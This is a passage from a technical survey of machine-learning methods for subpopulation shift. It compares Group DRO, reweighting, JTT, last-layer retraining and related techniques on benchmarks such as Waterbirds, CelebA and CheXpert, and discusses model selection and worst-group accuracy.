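In NOOCh under the co-occurrence criterion, group information accounts for 76% of the gain and the worst-case scheme for 13% if reweighting is the intermediate step. If resampling is the intermediate step, the shares are 41% and 50%. Under the gist criterion, group information accounts for 83% with reweighting and 65% with resampling, and the worst-case scheme for at most 9%. In Idrissi and colleagues' results, label balancing, group information and the worst-case scheme contribute about equally over four datasets. Without MultiNLI, group information accounts for 43% of the gain, the worst-case scheme for none, and label balancing for the rest.

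These shares leave out the group information used in model selection. Madras and Zemel chose the strength of each method using the larger of its validation losses on hard positives and hard negatives. Even focal loss and CVaR benefited from this, while ERM had no strength to choose, so some of the gain over ERM in their study may come from selection.

The ablation by Idrissi and colleagues separates the effect of using group labels for model selection from the effect of training with Group DRO. ERM without any group labels averages 57.9%, and Group DRO with group labels in both training and validation averages 80.5%. Using group labels to select the ERM model accounts for 15.6 of the 22.6 points between them (69%), and training with Group DRO adds the other 7.0.

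*Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness* (Madras and Zemel, 2021), a follow-up study, supports this conclusion. It found that different robust training methods learn practically identical internal features. When a separate procedure was used after training to make predictions from those features, the makeup of its validation data was the most important factor.

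## Benchmarks across several kinds of distribution shift

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few datasets in which an attribute is correlated with the label. Weighting may work differently when the main problem is a rare label, or when the test data contain attributes that never occur in training. Yang and colleagues built the SubpopBench benchmark to compare these cases. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data.

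### Results by kind of shift

The main comparison uses no group labels in training or validation, so methods that need groups use the class labels instead. "Group DRO" therefore puts more weight on whichever class has the highest loss, and reweighting and resampling balance the classes. Each algorithm got 16 random hyperparameter settings, and the best setting was rerun with three random seeds. Classifier retraining (CRT) first trains the whole network as usual, then fine-tunes only the last layer on class-balanced samples.

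The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. SC stands for spurious correlation, AI for attribute imbalance, CI for class imbalance and AG for attribute generalization, where some attributes are missing from the training data.

| Dataset | Shift | ERM | Reweighting | Resampling | Focal loss | CVaR | Group DRO | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | SC | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
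| MIMICNotes | CI | 24.2 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 19.1 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| CelebA | SC, CI | 57.6 | 69.6 | 74.1 | 56.9 | 60.2 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | AI, CI | 41.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 42.1 | 50.2 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | AI, CI | 63.2 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 67.8 |
| Waterbirds | SC, AI, CI | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| CXRMultisite | SC, AI, CI | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
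| MIMIC-CXR | AI | 68.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| MultiNLI | AI | 66.4 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 48.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| NICO++ | AI, CI, AG | 35.0 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| ImageNetBG | AG | 76.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | AG | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Average | | 49.2 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 46.3 | 55.7 | 58.1 |

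The paper's own summary has higher averages because its columns for MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17 don't match the worst-group accuracies in its detailed results. The Living17 column, for example, contains average accuracies. The table above uses the detailed results, and this barely changes the order of the methods.

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, do little for attribute imbalance, and don't help with unseen attributes. However, the gains above 10 points are all on MIMICNotes, CheXpert and CelebA, where the rarer label makes up roughly 10% to 15% of the data. On MetaShift, the only dataset with a spurious correlation and no other shift, no method in the table beats ERM by more than 1.4 points. Label balancing seems to help mainly when the group that fails belongs to a rare label.

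CXRMultisite shows how balancing the labels can fail when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. The task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital collections. By design, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. ERM predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone and is 98.3% accurate. Label-based Group DRO has an accuracy of 90.2% overall, 90.4% averaged over the two labels, and 50.2% averaged over the four groups. A rule that used only the collection an X-ray came from would score 90%, 90% and 50%. Balancing the labels therefore appears to have produced a model that identifies the hospital rather than pneumonia.

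### Higher worst-group accuracy with lower precision

The largest gains on rare labels also come with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision across the labels. On CheXpert, reweighting raises worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 73.7% but lowers worst-case precision from 42.3% to 29.0%.

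The rare label in CheXpert is "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no illness. The following counts for 1,000 patients roughly reproduce the published accuracies, assuming 100 of the patients have no finding.

| True label | ERM predicts no finding | ERM predicts a finding | Reweighting predicts no finding | Reweighting predicts a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (100) | 47 | 53 | 78 | 22 |
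| Finding (900) | 61 | 839 | 183 | 717 |

With reweighting, the model correctly labels 31 more of the healthy patients, raising accuracy on the rare label from 47% to 78%. But it also labels 122 more patients who do have a finding as "no finding", so the precision of that label falls from 44% (47/108) to 30% (78/261). Accuracy on the common label falls from 93% to 80% but stays above accuracy on the rare label, so worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect these extra errors, which could be the more serious kind in a clinic.

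Most of this change is a shift in the decision threshold. The AUC on CheXpert, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, is 85.4% for ERM and 86.2% for reweighting. On MIMICNotes it is 85.2% for both, although worst-group accuracy rises by 41 points. Moving the ERM model's threshold could probably have achieved much of the same gain without weighted training. Calibration also gets worse. On CheXpert, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies grows from 5.0 to 21.0 points.

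The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision is unavoidable only if the model's ranking of examples stays the same. On Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on balanced validation data, raises AUC from 91.0% to 96.8%, worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%, and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 78.3%. Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental because the two metrics are negatively correlated across their models on several datasets.

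DFR has an advantage on this dataset because the validation images contain each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so balancing them by label also balances the groups. DFR's score is therefore not a fair measure of what label information alone can do.

### Focal loss and CVaR across the datasets

The two loss-based methods have the lowest averages in the table, both below ERM. This is a fairer test of focal loss than Madras and Zemel's, because γ ranged from 0.5 to 5 here and they tried values only up to 1. Focal loss still improved worst-group accuracy by more than half a point on only one dataset, Waterbirds.

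The calibration results fit the theory that focal loss helps only overconfident models. Focal loss cut ERM's calibration error from 12.9 to 6.9 points on Waterbirds and from 11.1 to 5.3 on MultiNLI. On all four medical datasets, where ERM's error was 5.0 points or less, focal loss increased the error, for example from 2.2 to 8.1 on MIMICNotes and from 5.0 to 16.1 on CheXpert.

CVaR beats ERM by 6 points on Waterbirds and 8 on CheXpert, but fails badly elsewhere. On MIMICNotes, it predicts that every patient will survive, with an accuracy of 90.2% and a calibration error of 40.2 points, which implies an average confidence of about 50%. CVaR kept the largest losses down by making predictions close to one half, as it seemed to do on the COCO-Stuff photographs, and the model learned little that would help it recognize the patients who died.

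### What group labels add

The benchmark also has a setting with group labels in training, where Yang and colleagues choose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set. This makes all the scores somewhat too high. ERM doesn't use the group labels in training, so the change in its score between settings gives a rough idea of how much this selection raises scores.

| Dataset | ERM, ordinary selection | ERM, test-set selection | Reweighting by label | Reweighting by group | Group DRO on labels | Group DRO on groups |
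|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 68.8 | 64.1 | 76.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 63.7 | 59.3 | 72.5 | 61.5 | 70.6 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 62.6 | 69.6 | 89.7 | 68.3 | 89.0 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 19.3 |

The gains from group labels are much larger than the change in ERM's score. Group labels also help under attribute imbalance, where Group DRO beats ERM by 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and 9.2 on MultiNLI. Part of the failure on attribute imbalance in the main comparison therefore comes from giving the methods the wrong groups. The choice between Group DRO and reweighting has a less consistent effect. Group DRO is clearly better on MultiNLI, as in the two earlier studies, while reweighting is better on Waterbirds. On CXRMultisite, the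 two methods' scores vary by 8 and 14 points between runs, and neither model would be usable.

Yang and colleagues also tested where in the network balancing helps. They trained the feature extractor and the final classifier separately, each with or without balancing, and averaged the results across datasets with the same dominant shift.

| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
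|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

This agrees with the theoretical argument for learning features from the original data and rebalancing only the last layer. The features from ERM seem good enough for spurious correlations and class imbalance. For attribute imbalance, the small gain comes from better features. Neither kind of balancing helps with attributes missing from the training data.

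### Attributes that never occur in training

Three datasets test models on attributes that they did not see in training. In ImageNetBG, the test images show objects on randomly swapped backgrounds. In Living17, the test images come from animal subclasses that were not in the training set. NICO++ combines 60 classes with six contexts, such as grass or water, and Yang and colleagues removed from the training set every combination with fewer than 75 images.

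Label reweighting and ERM have identical scores on ImageNetBG and Living17 because the classes in each dataset are the same size, so every weight is 1. The weights differ between classes only on NICO++, where all six alternatives to ERM in the main table do worse than ERM. The size of the gap is unreliable, because scores such as 25.0% and 33.3% with no variation between runs suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

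Reweighting can't directly help a group that is missing from the training data, because the group has no losses to multiply. Suppose a cow detector is trained on photographs from fields and roads but none from beaches. Two detectors that make the same predictions on the fields and roads get the same training loss under every weighting, even if one is right on 95% of beach photographs and the other on 10%. Group DRO has the same limit, since it prepares a detector for new mixtures of fields and roads but not for beaches. *Contextures* (2025) defines subpopulation shift as two different distributions on the same set of samples, which excludes groups missing from training.

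Weighting may still help indirectly. Balancing fields against roads makes grass a less useful cue during training, and a detector that relies on the cow's shape instead should do better on a beach. However, the objective does not guarantee that the detector will rely on shape, because it may learn another cue that fields and roads share and beaches lack.

Missing examples can also be a problem inside a known group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset. Worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most of the baselines, while the paper's own method, which allows for changes within groups, held up better. Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use, but the species in a group can change while its label, such as "waterbird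 on land", stays the same.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) had already tested this kind of shift on a larger scale, using real datasets in which the test examples come from new hospitals, wildlife cameras or regions. Group DRO and similar methods rarely beat ERM on these datasets. A new hospital may use different scanners or staining methods, so its data are seldom just a new mixture of the old hospitals' data.

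*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found much the same in DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms for training on several domains and predicting on another. When ERM was carefully implemented and tuned, it matched or beat the best results on every dataset. The paper argues that earlier comparisons were unreliable because their choices of data, network and model selection were inconsistent, and that an algorithm without a rule for model selection is incomplete. SubpopBench takes its random hyperparameter search from this work. Both older benchmarks predate today's large pretrained models, so they are better evidence about the algorithms than about how well current networks handle data from a new hospital.

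More varied pretraining data can make up for some of what the training set lacks. Yang and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune the same vision transformer from three different sets of weights, each produced by supervised pretraining.

| Pretraining data | NICO++ | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million images | 33.3 | 49.4 | 40.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 50.0 | 69.9 | 47.5 |
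| SWAG, 3.6 billion Instagram images | 50.0 | 82.7 | 52.5 |

The 17-point gain on NICO++ is larger than the gain from any algorithm in the main comparison, although the small test groups make this score unreliable too. Pretraining on more data does not guarantee a better score. On Waterbirds, the image encoder of a CLIP model trained on 2.3 billion image–text pairs reached 45.2%, below the same network pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

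### Choosing models by worst-class accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues found that average validation accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing models. Yang and colleagues looked for a better one that still needs no group labels. For each trained model, they used various validation scores to decide when to stop, then compared the results with the best stopping point on the test set. The table shows how much lower worst-group accuracy was than at that best point, averaged over the 12 datasets.

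| Validation score used for stopping | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 2.4 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 3.4 |
| AUC | 6.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 |
| Calibration error | 17.9 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy worked best on 10 of the 12 datasets. Selecting by overall accuracy did especially poorly on CheXpert, where it lowered results by 31 points, because a model can score high by predicting the common label for nearly everyone. Worst-class accuracy reveals this failure without any knowledge of the groups.

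This test used the selection criterion only to decide when to stop training. In the full comparison, which also used it to choose hyperparameters, removing group labels from the validation data lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average across datasets, but the drops were large on two standard datasets. The methods in the next table all train on class labels alone.

| Dataset and method | Group labels in validation | Worst-class accuracy in validation |
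|---|---|---|
| CelebA, reweighting | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments, reweighting | 69.9 | 59.3 |
| CivilComments, Group DRO | 69.5 | 61.5 |

On CelebA, men make up under 6% of the blond training images. If the validation set has a similar mix, accuracy on the blond class mostly measures accuracy on blond women, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on blond men. Worst-class accuracy is a sensible default without group labels, and much better than overall accuracy, but it can't reveal that a model fails on a small group within a class it otherwise classifies well.

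### Whether the ranking has held since 2023

Later papers mostly introduce new methods, so they are weaker evidence on this than a neutral benchmark would be. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists SubpopBench baselines on nine datasets, but its ERM scores were almost certainly copied from the 2023 results, so they don't test the old ranking again. The scores and their variation between runs match the 2023 ones to the decimal on eight of the nine datasets.

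Retraining the last layer (DFR) was still a strong baseline in 2025. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) treats DFR as the best existing method that uses the same number of group labels. The paper's own method, which learns a separate weight for each training example, beats DFR by an average of 1.0 point across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It also beats Group DRO, which needs more group labels. The 1-point gain over DFR is small compared with the differences tuning alone can produce.

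*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables, and compares its method with 30 baselines on six datasets, including records of income and bank customers. The method uses no true group labels in training or model selection. The paper's "worst" score is more lenient than the worst-group accuracy in SubpopBench because it is the lowest of four group accuracies for each attribute, averaged over attributes. A model whose lowest group accuracy is 60% on one attribute and 80% on another would score 70%.

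These studies are consistent with the 2023 result that retraining the last layer works well, but they do not establish how reweighting, resampling and Group DRO rank for large pretrained image and language models.

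## Experiments with few or no group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to record the background of every photograph or the identities mentioned in every comment. If group information matters more than the weighting scheme, an important question is how little of it is enough. Some methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. Others use a small set of examples with group labels to refit the last layer of a network, or to choose which training examples to weight or delete.

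### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) relies on the tendency of a briefly trained network to learn the spurious correlation first. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model by ERM for T epochs, stopping before it can fit every example.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears λ times and every other example once.
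4. Train the final model on the new set by ERM.

Training needs no group labels. They come in only when worst-group accuracy on validation data decides T, λ and the other hyperparameters.

On Waterbirds, the rates in *Just Train Twice* imply an error set of about 260 images.

| Group | Training images | Approximate number in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70 |
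| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 138 |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. The first model probably gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT seems to correct for label imbalance as well as for the background. With λ = 50, predicting the label from the background works for about 65% of the new training set, compared with 95% of the original.

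Replacing every image in JTT's error set with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore appears to work by roughly labeling groups rather than by finding especially informative examples.

Keeping JTT's error set fixed matters. When the researchers updated it from the final model's current mistakes every 10 or 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% and 72.1%, compared with 86.8% and 88.6% when they updated it every 30 or 50 epochs. Frequent updates make JTT more like CVaR, which drops an example as soon as its loss falls. During CVaR training on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land that received extra weight sometimes fell to 20%, while JTT's error set always contained nearly 90% of them.

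### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train two networks at the same time in *Learning from Failure*. They make one rely on the spurious attribute as much as possible and use its failures to weight the examples for the other.

The biased network minimizes the generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is between 0 and 1. Its gradient is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary cross-entropy gradient, but one at p = 0.05 keeps only 12%. This weighting is roughly the reverse of focal loss, since it favors examples that are already easy for the network.

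The other network trains with cross-entropy, and each example gets the weight

W = ℓ_biased / (ℓ_biased + ℓ_other)

where the two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the two networks on that example. Suppose a landbird on land has a loss of 0.01 in the biased network and 0.11 in the other. Its weight is about 0.08. A waterbird on land with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 has a weight of 0.75. If the second network then learns this image and its loss falls to 0.1, the weight rises to 0.97. Unlike in CVaR, the image keeps its weight after the network has learned it, because the biased network still gets it wrong.

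The method assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the label. Nam and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, where each digit usually has its own color. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, a network trained to recognize digits was 50.3% accurate on test images whose colors were unrelated to the digits. A network trained to recognize colors on the same images was 99.97% accurate, so the correlation did not hurt accuracy when the label was the easier feature to learn.

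The next table shows accuracy on test data where label and attribute are unrelated. Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each object class with one type of image distortion.

| Dataset | Training images that follow the correlation | ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
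| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Learning from Failure beats Group DRO here without using group labels, but the comparison puts Group DRO at a disadvantage. Ten digits and ten colors make 100 groups. When 99.5% of training images have their digit's usual color, the 90 unusual combinations have only about three images each, so Group DRO must adjust their weights based on very noisy loss estimates. The score is also an average over groups, while Group DRO is trained to minimize the loss on the worst group.

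The biased network has to be strongly biased. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy on Colored MNIST at 99% fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ERM. Trained this way, the network learns some of the digits' shapes as well as their colors, so its mistakes are a less reliable sign of an unusual color.

### Dependence on labeled validation data

*Just Train Twice* compares both methods with CVaR and Group DRO. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, first with hyperparameters chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, then with hyperparameters chosen by average accuracy.

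| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | – | – |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | – | – |

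With group labels in the validation set, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on average. It closes only about half of the gap on MultiNLI, where the error set contains about 60,000 examples and 2.2% of them come from the worst group. However, Idrissi and colleagues found JTT barely better than a more carefully tuned ERM.

Without group labels in the validation set, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy favors weaker regularization and longer training, and example weights lose their effect under those conditions.

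The validation set can be small, however. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 validation images, about a tenth of the usual number. With half as many images, it fell to 76.0%. This isn't surprising, because a sample that small contains about seven waterbirds on land, so a single mistake changes that group's accuracy by about 15 points. On CelebA, 993 images were enough, although only about nine of them would be blond men.

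Wrong labels are a greater problem, because mislabeled examples also end up in the error set. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped, mislabeled examples could outnumber birds on unusual backgrounds in that set by about four to one. Jo and colleagues report that correcting labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors works when wrong labels are spread evenly, but degrades badly when they occur only in the rare groups.

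### Refitting only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses group labels to fit part of the model, not just to choose hyperparameters. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains a network by ERM on all the training data. It then discards the final layer, freezes the rest, and fits a new linear classifier to the network's features on a small group-balanced set.

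On Waterbirds, the balanced set comes from the validation data and has at most 133 images per group, or 532 in all. The network produces 2,048 features, so the new classifier has more features than training examples. DFR therefore uses an L1 penalty, which sets many feature weights to zero, and averages ten classifiers fitted to different balanced samples.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
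|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR beats Group DRO or comes within 3 points of it on every dataset, with no group labels in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that refitting on held-out data works much better than refitting on training data. This fits the theory, since the loss on examples the network has already fitted is small, so reweighting them has little effect.

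These results suggest that the ERM network had already learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain gray background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on gray |
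|---|---|---|
| 50% on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could recognize nearly all the birds when the background was removed. Part of this ability may come from pretraining, because all these networks started from ImageNet weights.

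Results were more mixed in an experiment without pretraining. Each image had a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, and the top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A linear classifier fitted to their features could still recover the object when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. At 99%, the classifier recovered all three kinds of object almost as well as a network trained on the objects alone, which suggests that a few exceptions to the correlation can be enough for a network to learn the harder feature.

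Refitting the last layer can't create features that the network lacks, and it can't always make full use of those it has. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. When an image's texture and shape disagreed, refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks can discard useful attributes before the last layer, and reports significant gains from fitting the classifier to selected features from all layers.

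### Balancing classes instead of groups

DFR combines held-out data, class balance and group balance. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) separates their effects by refitting the last layer on the same held-out data with no balancing, with balanced classes, and with balanced groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

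| Balance in the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 63.0% |
| Classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| Groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% | 83.0% |

Refitting with balanced classes needs no group labels, even for choosing hyperparameters. On average, it reaches 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing. Balancing classes closes about three quarters of the 20-point gap between no balancing and group balancing.

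Results on individual datasets vary widely around the average. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, balancing the classes of the held-out data largely balances the groups as well, and the refit does about as well as DFR. On CelebA, men remain a small minority of the blond faces after class balancing, and the refit scores 13 points below DFR. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes almost nothing.

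A refit can help even with only a few examples from the worst groups. LaBonte and colleagues started with group-balanced data and replaced worst-group examples with others of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave, on average, 67% of the balanced data's improvement over ERM. In CelebA, that quarter was 23 blond men in a set of 368 faces.

LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether to set aside some training data for the refit when no separate held-out set exists. Training on 95% of the data and refitting the last layer with balanced classes on the other 5% raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points compared with class-balanced training on all the data. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, where the network apparently needed all the data. The gain is puzzling because both parts of the data have the same group imbalance, and the paper doesn't explain it. One possible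 reason is that the network hasn't already fitted the 5%, so class balancing can still change the classifier.

Their other method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), looks for rare examples in the held-out data. Its best version picks the examples on which a fully trained network and an early-stopped copy disagree most, then continues training the last layer on them with balanced classes. It averaged 81.7%, close to DFR, and needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples. Picking examples at random averaged 79.2%, though, so choosing them by disagreement may have added little. On CelebA, random selection varied by over 6 points between runs.

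SELF clearly improved on selection by mistakes in one case, CivilComments, where selecting examples by disagreement reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy and selecting misclassified examples reached 62.7%. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset falls as training continues, whereas JTT assumes that early models do worst on rare groups.

### Choosing weights and deletions with a small labeled set

A small set with group labels can also show which of the many unlabeled training examples are useful. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* uses half of the validation set for this. The method, GSR, trains a network by ERM on 90% of the training data, then repeatedly fits the last layer to the other 10% with adjustable example weights. After each fit, it estimates how a slightly larger weight on example i would change the loss on each labeled group g:

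influence of i on g = −∇L_g · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Here ∇L_g and ∇ℓ_i are the gradients of the group's loss and the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that giving the example more weight would reduce the group's loss. GSR uses these values to adjust the weights, prioritizing the groups with the highest losses. The calculation is practical because the last layer has few parameters and its regularized loss is convex. Leaving out H lowered average worst-group accuracy from 82.5% to 79.4%.

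GSR beat DFR by an average of 1.0 point across four datasets. It gained 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments, matched DFR on Waterbirds, and lost 1.3 points on CelebA. The weights that worked best did not give every group the same total weight. On MultiNLI, GSR reached 78.5%, about the same as Group DRO and well above the roughly 69% that Idrissi and colleagues got from fully balanced groups. This supports their suggestion that full balancing is too drastic on MultiNLI.

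GSR was also robust to wrong class labels. Flipping up to 40% of them in the data used for the refit barely lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because GSR gave mislabeled examples from rare groups weights close to zero. The labeled half of the validation set kept its correct labels in this test, and GSR needs at least that much reliable data.

POTER, a method by Jo and colleagues, embeds the images with a pretrained network. Within each class, it then calculates the least movement needed to turn the training distribution into the reference set's distribution (the optimal transport distance). Each training example gets a score f_i, which measures how much this distance would increase if the example had more weight. The example's training weight is proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The final network then needs only one ordinary training run.

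*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, introduces D3M, which deletes training examples instead. D3M estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's margin on each validation example. It averages these effects within each group, then adds up the averages, with weights proportional to the exponential of each group's loss. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.5, their weights are 0.20 and 0.80. A training photograph that raises the first group's average margin by 0.04 and lowers the second's by 0.02 then gets a score of 0.20 × 0.04 − 0.80 × 0.02 = −0.008. D3M deletes all examples with negative scores and retrains the model.

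On a CelebA task of classifying faces as old or young, undersampling to balance the groups deleted 2.4 times as many examples as D3M, yet its worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 75.6% for D3M. Group size is therefore a crude guide to which examples to discard. But D3M needs many training runs to estimate each example's effect (100 in these experiments), whereas DFR needs one run and a quick refit.

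Across four tasks, D3M averaged 82.2% and DFR averaged 80.6%. On Waterbirds, however, the Group DRO and JTT baselines scored 72.5% and 63.6%, far below the 91.4% and 86.7% in earlier papers, so D3M's lead over these two methods is hard to interpret.

A version called Auto-D3M uses no group labels. Within each class, it looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest, and treats them as a group. It averaged 79.0%, compared with 56.9% for ERM. No method can protect every possible group, because any imperfect classifier's errors could themselves be defined as a group. Auto-D3M relies on the assumption that predictions for the groups that matter depend on different training examples.

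### Inferred groups in 2026

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, infers groups by blurring each training image and checking whether a fully trained network changes its prediction. On Waterbirds, this check flagged 462 images. Of these, 169 (37%) showed birds on unusual backgrounds, which was 70% of all such images. Splitting each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampling equally from the four resulting sets raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

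This evidence is limited, as Kumar acknowledges. Kumar used one dataset and one random seed, and did not test other blur sizes or compare the method directly with other ways of inferring groups. The ERM baseline is also low compared with the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from ERM after tuning it with group labels.

Kumar attributes the changed predictions to memorization, reasoning that a network's fit to exceptions is more fragile than its fit to a general rule. A simpler explanation may be that the network relies on the background when an image is blurred, since blur removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the color and layout of the background. If so, the method might fail when blur also removes the spurious attribute.

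In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use three real datasets and one synthetic dataset. They average each class's features and measure how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. They then split the training data at the median of this margin and penalize the network if the two halves would need different classifiers. Finally, they refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keep the version that then has the highest worst-group accuracy.

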